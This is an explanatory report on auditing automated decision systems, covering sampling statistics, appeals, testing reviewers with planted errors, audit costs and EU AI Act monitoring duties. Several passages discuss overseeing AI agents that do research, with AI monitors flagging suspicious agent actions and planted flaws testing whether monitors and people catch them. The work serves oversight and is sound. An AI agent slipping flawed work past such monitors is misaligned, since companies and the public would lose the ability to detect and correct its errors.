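An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If one decision in 1,000 were wrong, a sample of 3,000 would still miss every error about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). When an audit finds no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate. Lonkar's formal results include the same principle, that the upper limit on risk stays above zero even when no errors are observed.

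A small number of audits can detect a common failure, even though they give a poor estimate of how common it is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checks on AI companies' automated research. According to its calculations, if a quarter of the audited work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the estimate more when real errors are rare. If they wrongly object to 1% of the 2,940 correct decisions in the example, they add 29 false errors to the 60 real ones, and the estimated error rate rises from 2% to 3%. A second reviewer should check every case that the first marks as wrong and some that the first approves.

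Auditors should also reach their own answer before they see the software's. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used AI to look for legally regulated data in 19,405 research publications, and a human reviewer checked a sample of 1,000 without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. After the audit, the researchers cut one of the AI's main counts by almost 60%.

### Rare and severe errors

A random audit will usually miss errors that are rare but severe. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions a month and wrongly and permanently bans 20 people. A random sample of 3,000 decisions has a 94% chance of including none of those bans. But if the platform makes only 5,000 permanent bans a month, auditing 1,000 of them at random gives about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

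Auditors can also use a score to choose which suspicious decisions to review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked automated hiring decisions by an estimate of how biased each was. The top 5% of decisions contained 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% in a random 5%. A fixed number of reviewers could therefore help many more of these candidates by starting with the highest-ranked decisions.

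The other 45% of harmed candidates were further down the ranking, where an auditor who trusted the score would never have looked. The organisation also can't assume that the error rate in a suspicious group holds for all its decisions. *Comprehension Audits* recommends choosing some audits at random, either across the whole organisation or within each part of it, so that managers can track trends.

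How auditors divide a sample among groups affects the accuracy of their estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered exam questions correctly, using 200 human-checked answers from groups sorted by the model's confidence. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Sampling from the groups reduced the error to 2.5 points when larger groups supplied more answers, but raised it to 4.6 points when every group supplied the same number.

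### How many errors appeals reach

An organisation can use a random audit to estimate what share of errors its appeals miss. If the people affected had appealed against 6 of the 60 errors in the example, the estimate would be that about 10% of errors lead to an appeal. With only 60 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. Auditors should wait until the deadline for appeals has passed, or they will count people who were still going to appeal as people who didn't.

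The organisation knows how many appeals succeeded in the whole month, so it can narrow the range for the share of errors that appeals correct. If 1,600 of 5,000 appeals succeeded and there were 15,000 to 25,000 errors in total, appeals corrected between 6% and 11% of them. The audit can also show how many people appealed against a real error and lost.

Even without an audit, the number of successful appeals gives a minimum for the number of errors, as it did for YouTube in 2020. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that low participation or slow appeals only lower this minimum, but that it no longer holds if reviewers reverse correct decisions. The study recommends having reviewers who don't know the outcome recheck a sample of granted appeals. It also recommends that platforms report what share of removals people could appeal, since even an appeals process with an excellent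 record does little for people who can't use it.

People need to be able to find the appeal button, and the reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision and enough time to investigate it. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analysed 27 appeals at an online retailer. Reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps when they overturned a decision and 2.0 when they didn't. The sample is tiny, but if overturning a decision takes more work, a company that judges reviewers by cases closed per hour is probably rewarding them for leaving decisions as they are.

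Appeals also fail when the model that made the decision judges the appeal. Suppose 2,000 people appeal against wrong decisions. Independent reviewers would correct 1,600 of them, but the same model would repeat most of its mistakes and correct only 400.

If a company uses AI to review appeals, using a different model from the one that made the original decision would help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system found 71, but all of them together found 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Many wrongful decisions also involve missing information, such as a payslip that nobody asked for, so the company should also have people recheck a random sample of the refusals.

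### Reviewers who approve everything

Human reviewers can fail in the same way as an LLM judge. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that such policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. Green later gave a practical reason for the failure of oversight in the Financial Times, which is that the people who oversee an algorithm have many cases to get through and little time (summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

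Qualified people miss errors even in formal settings. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal filing that cited cases that did not exist. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the invented cases in an order that an appeals court later threw out. The paper also cites research in which AI summaries of medical records contained invented information in 1.47% of cases. A reviewer who approved everything would be right about 67 times in 68, and could easily stop reading closely.

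Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. This would take longer than writing "a person will check each decision" into a policy, but it could have exposed how often Michigan's fraud investigators were wrong.

Green's critique is strongest against policies that rely on a person to catch errors one case at a time. It gives less reason to doubt a random audit, in which a reviewer has time for each case and doesn't see the algorithm's answer first. Human judgment also improved some automated decisions, such as the car-parts merchants' orders for new products. An organisation has to test its own reviewers to find out whether they improve its decisions.

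An organization can test its reviewers by slipping decisions it knows to be right or wrong into their queues, for example 50 of each. A reviewer who approves everything will miss all 50 errors. The test also needs correct decisions because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error but overturn 50 sound decisions. Lonkar suggests recording how often reviewers correct a machine error, accept one, change a correct answer or pass on a case they can't settle.

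Organizations can also plant known errors to test their whole chain of checks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) looks at companies where AI agents do research and AI monitors report the agents' suspicious actions to people. It proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the people. It found no company that had run and published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

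The time available for checking can matter as much as the checker's ability. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer short financial briefs with nine figures each. Some of the briefs contained one planted mistake. The reviewer caught about a third of the mistakes when it could look up one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment did not test people, but even a conscientious human reviewer can't do much better with time to check only one figure in nine.

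Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers can learn to recognise them. The organisation must also make sure that no planted decision takes effect.

### Stops, surveys and outside reports

Audits take weeks, so someone must be able to stop a dangerous fault at once, as Amazon's agents can stop sales of a product. With a decision system, the least disruptive way to do this is often to pause the consequences of its decisions. If a collections clerk hears from three people who never received a fraud notice, the clerk could suspend collection of every debt from that batch while someone investigates. The agency would lose a little interest on the debts if the notices turned out to be fine.

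The authority to stop an automated system disappears if managers punish people for false alarms, or if the last person who holds it leaves. The organisation should name a replacement and test the stop procedure, including at night.

Surveys can reach people who had a problem but didn't report it. The organisation picks people at random from everyone who received a decision or contacted its bot, and asks them whether the matter was settled. Suppose it calls 600 people, 400 answer, and 40 of those report an unsolved problem. That is 10% of those who answered, but the rate among all 600 could be anywhere from about 7% to 40%, depending on the 200 who didn't answer. Trying again to reach some of those 200 is therefore more useful than adding new names to the sample.

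A survey can't find errors that people don't know about. Many of the Michigan claimants would have told a caller in 2014 that they had no problem with the agency. Few people will volunteer that they received too much money, either.

Outsiders, such as the Austin school district with its bus cameras, sometimes know things that neither the organisation nor the individual customer does. They need a way to send reports to someone who can change the system, and to submit a hundred similar cases together. Independent dispute bodies can also pass on patterns they find. De Troya and colleagues note that a Dutch municipality must cooperate with its ombudsman's investigations, while civil society groups have no formal authority and rely on research and publicity.

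Public registers of algorithms could help such groups, but Dutch auditors and researchers have found that registers contain too little information to be useful or are too technical for most citizens. Rotterdam's auditors could not tell whom the city's register was for. Some critics suggest writing registers for watchdogs and oversight bodies, which have the expertise to use the details.

### From a confirmed error to a change

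The organisation should record the cause of every confirmed error, who is responsible for fixing it, what that person changed and when. Otherwise, staff can correct the same mistake for thousands of people without changing the rule that caused it.

If 24 of the 60 errors in the audit come from one form that the software misreads, fixing that fault would prevent about 8,000 errors a month. The organisation should then search its old decisions for the same form and correct any errors, including for people who never complained. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest turning recurring corrections into automatic checks, and keeping the evidence each reviewer saw so that others can later examine the decision.

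*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes timing three stages separately: from an AI agent's action to a monitor's warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. A company whose monitors respond in seconds can still take months to fix a problem. Better detection may even lengthen the second stage, because people have more warnings to review.

Targets can undo these measures, because a manager who earns a bonus for few complaints has a reason to hide the complaint form, and one who must reduce confirmed errors has a reason to confirm fewer. The organisation could instead judge managers by the audited error rate and how quickly they fix known faults. Someone outside their department should draw the audit sample and choose the auditors, because the managers would have a reason to choose lenient auditors.

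### Cost and who pays

The checks take little labour compared with what automation saves, at least for a large organisation. In the invented example, suppose deciding a case by hand takes ten minutes.

| Work each month | Cases | Minutes per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 3,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Targeted audit of severe decisions | 1,000 | 15 | 250 |
| Random 1% decided by people | 10,000 | 10 | 1,667 |
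| Appeals decided by people | 5,000 | 30 | 2,500 |
| Survey calls | 600 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | | | 4,967 |

The checks would take about 31 full-time staff, each working 160 hours a month. Deciding all million cases by hand would take about 1,040 staff, so the checks use 3% of the original labour. The estimate leaves out managers, software and the work of fixing faults.

A small organisation would need to audit a much larger share of its decisions to get the same margin of error. If it made 10,000 decisions a month, it would need to audit about 2,300. It could instead accept a wider margin, combine its results over a year or share the cost with others that use the same software.

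The organisation pays for these checks, while the people affected suffer much of the harm from errors that nobody finds. An organisation that considers only its own budget will therefore check too little. Damages, fines and fees for outside reviews make it pay for some of that harm, but only after someone has discovered the error.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring of high-risk systems. These include AI in products covered by EU safety law and stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An ordinary customer service bot would usually fall outside these groups. A program like Michigan's MiDAS might too, because MiDAS only followed rules that people had written, and the Act defines AI as a system that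 infers from its input how to produce an output.

Article 72 applies to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must collect and analyse data on its performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, and follow a written plan, according to *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The article does not require random audits. A provider that analysed only the complaints its customers passed on could claim to be monitoring its system, but would have little idea how often the system was wrong.

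Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses certain risks, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The article doesn't require them to test whether the overseers catch errors.

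Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short for someone like Khadija Cole, who testified that she learned of Michigan's fraud findings more than a year after the agency made them. Providers must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

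| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act, which the amendment left in place for Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Main requirements and deployers' duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for high-risk AI in regulated products |
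| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats Article 72's monitoring duty and the duty to report serious incidents as binding since August 2026 on providers of AI in some regulated products. But the monitoring is meant to check that systems meet requirements that don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, and the EU also postponed most of the rules that define a high-risk system. Providers can therefore argue that they have little to monitor yet. The guidance due in 2027 will include a template that providers need not use, in place of the binding one that the Commission was supposed to adopt by February 2026.

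The Commission's AI Office directly supervises some systems, including AI built into very large online platforms. It can act on complaints and charge companies that break the rules the full cost of its supervision in those cases.

Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits agency that starts using a high-risk system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.
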